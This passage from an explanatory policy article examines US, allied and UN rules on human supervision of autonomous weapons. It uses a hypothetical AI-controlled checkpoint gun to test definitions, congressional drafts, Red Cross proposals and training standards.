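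The memorandum, which shows what the revision should favour, tells the national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to make sure that AI systems are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. The checkpoint gun could meet that definition even if the Marine had no real chance of stopping the first shot, because switching the gun off after it had killed a family would be corrective action.

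The agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If the gun's developer discovered that the software misclassified brake failure as an attack, it could warn the Marines but could not switch the gun off without approval. This restriction is reasonable, since Marines could die if a supplier disabled their defences during an attack, but it means the people at the post need a quick way to act on such a warning.

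Suppliers also can't count on their contracts to require human approval. Liang reports that the Pentagon moved in 2026 to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. When the AI company Anthropic refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon took coercive action against it.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona who fought in Iraq as a Marine, objected to the rushed revision a week after Trump ordered it. Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that weakening the safeguards would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians in countries that host US forces. Those countries might then restrict American bases or flights. He also warned that an adversary could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident. At a checkpoint, this might not require hacking, because someone who had learned what the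 gun reacted to could send an unsuspecting driver towards it in a car with bad brakes.

Gallego asked Hegseth six questions, including what would protect local civilians and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had its own staff to address civilian harm. He requested answers by 26 June. Horowitz was less worried about the revision. He told NOTUS he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, though he thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role into law.

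*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the revised definition should also cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons. This could matter at a large checkpoint where one program monitors several roads and assigns cars to separate guns. Under the present wording, a manufacturer might present each gun as a simple remote-controlled device, even though the program chooses the targets.

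CSIS also argues against delay. Russia is learning from autonomous weapons in Ukraine, and the think tank argues that the United States cannot match that by deliberating. But it recommends experimenting in the military's own training exercises. The military could test a checkpoint gun there on hundreds of staged approaches without endangering civilians, which is compatible with most of what Gallego wants.

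### What the Senate committee wrote

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put its own rules for autonomous weapons into the draft defence bill for 2027. According to Liang, the text kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. Weapons would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
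- include a way to intervene or end an engagement
- have fail-safes that permit manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection

A gun with a Marine on the loop could satisfy every item. The committee would have required a way to intervene, but a stop button would meet that requirement even if nobody had time to press it.

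The records would be a bigger improvement. After the shooting of the family whose brakes failed, investigators could use them to find out whether the software had reacted to the car's speed, its position in the lane or something else.

The committee also wanted a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If Marines reported every time they stopped the gun from shooting a harmless car, commanders could calculate how often flags at that post were right, which they could not do from accident reports alone. The Pentagon's testing office would have had to ensure that the weapons worked against realistic opponents, although the department proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds in its budget request.

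The House took a lighter approach. Basumallik and colleagues report that its draft gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy and required procedures for identifying who was responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. At the post, the watch list could name someone for each job. That would help an inquiry, but it might also make it easier to blame a Marine who had 1.4 seconds to act.

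None of this had become law by 8 December 2026. A vote to open debate on the Senate bill failed in July, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212, according to Williams's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). On 8 December each chamber released a new version, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two still differed. The House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a section on standards for autonomous weapons that defend against small drones, which have no driver whose intentions a Marine would need to judge.

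### The Red Cross proposal and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, took a much stricter position in 2021. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those designed or used to target people. It would limit the rest to certain targets, places, periods and situations, and require effective human supervision and a way to intervene in time.

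With a Marine on the loop, the checkpoint gun would probably fall under the proposed ban on targeting people, because it would fire at a driver based on what the driver seemed to intend. Classifying the car as the target would not make the gun acceptable, because the Red Cross suggests restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, and to situations without civilians. A car on a public road meets neither condition. With a Marine in the loop, the same gun would fall outside the proposal because a person would select each target, even if that Marine approved whatever the screen recommended.

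Governments have discussed these weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Drafts from the talks would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgment", which the United States prefers, with "control", which many other states want. The difference could matter at the checkpoint if a lieutenant exercises judgment by setting up the gun carefully but a Marine cannot stop it in time and so lacks control.

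Even close allies use different wording. The Cove reports that Britain's rules call for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Forty-two states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the UN talks in September 2025, but Australia was not among them. If Marines share a post with allied troops, the allies' lawyers might therefore not let their own troops operate the same gun in the same mode.

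Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient without new binding rules. India has also opposed a binding treaty as premature. The United States has objected to making "control" the standard, arguing that an automated weapon can sometimes carry out a commander's intentions more accurately than a manual one. This is a good argument for guided missiles but a weaker one for checkpoints, where aiming is easy and the difficulty is knowing whether to shoot.

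The UN talks work by consensus, so a few governments can hold up an agreement. The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority, but they do not bind states. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that operate without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war. A manufacturer would surely argue that a Marine with a stop button counts as oversight. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026, and their programme of work now runs to 2028. Even if they agree on a protocol, it will bind only the states that join it.

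### What Trump and Xi said

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that they needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

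Even a written commitment to keep humans "involved" would do little to define supervision at a checkpoint. A Marine who approves the shot is involved, as is one who watches the gun fire, and a commander who switched it on that morning could also claim to be. Without an agreed meaning or a way to inspect the gun's settings, neither country could show that the other had violated the commitment.

### How much time, how many tasks and what training

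None of the rules in force gives the Marine a minimum time to decide. The directive requires engagements to fit the commander's intentions, and the Red Cross wants timely intervention, but neither specifies how long a person needs. The Senate committee did not set one either, since its text leaves human judgment undefined, according to NOTUS.

The Pentagon's standard for base gates normally allows a guard 3 seconds to react, but a Marine deciding whether to stop a gun has no equivalent allowance.

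The directive sets no limit on how many guns one Marine may supervise or how long a watch may last, and it does not address whether the supervisor may also search cars and answer the radio. It requires the under secretary for research to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but these concern the machine's performance. A gun could meet them in tests with a rested operator and one car at a time, then go to a post where a tired corporal is watching three lanes.

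Training comes closest to having a standard. The Pentagon directive requires the military services to certify that operators have learned what the weapon can do, its tactics and the rules for using it. Operators and commanders must also understand its limitations in realistic conditions. But the directive does not specify training hours, a passing score or how often to retest, and it does not require operators to show that they can catch the machine's mistakes.

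More specialised training may follow. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that planners for a new military command were due to give the services directions on robotics careers by 4 December 2026. A robotics career field could produce Marines who know these weapons well, but it would not give them more time to assess a car at a checkpoint.

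The Marine Corps could set minimums without waiting for Congress or the UN talks in Geneva, because the directive already requires the services to write training and procedures for each weapon. Those procedures could forbid on-the-loop mode wherever the road left the supervisor less than a tested minimum time to intervene, assign one Marine to each gun with no other duties, and bar anyone from supervising who had not recently passed a drill with both harmless cars and realistic attacks. Tests would first have to establish the minimums, using tired Marines and a machine that sometimes made mistakes.
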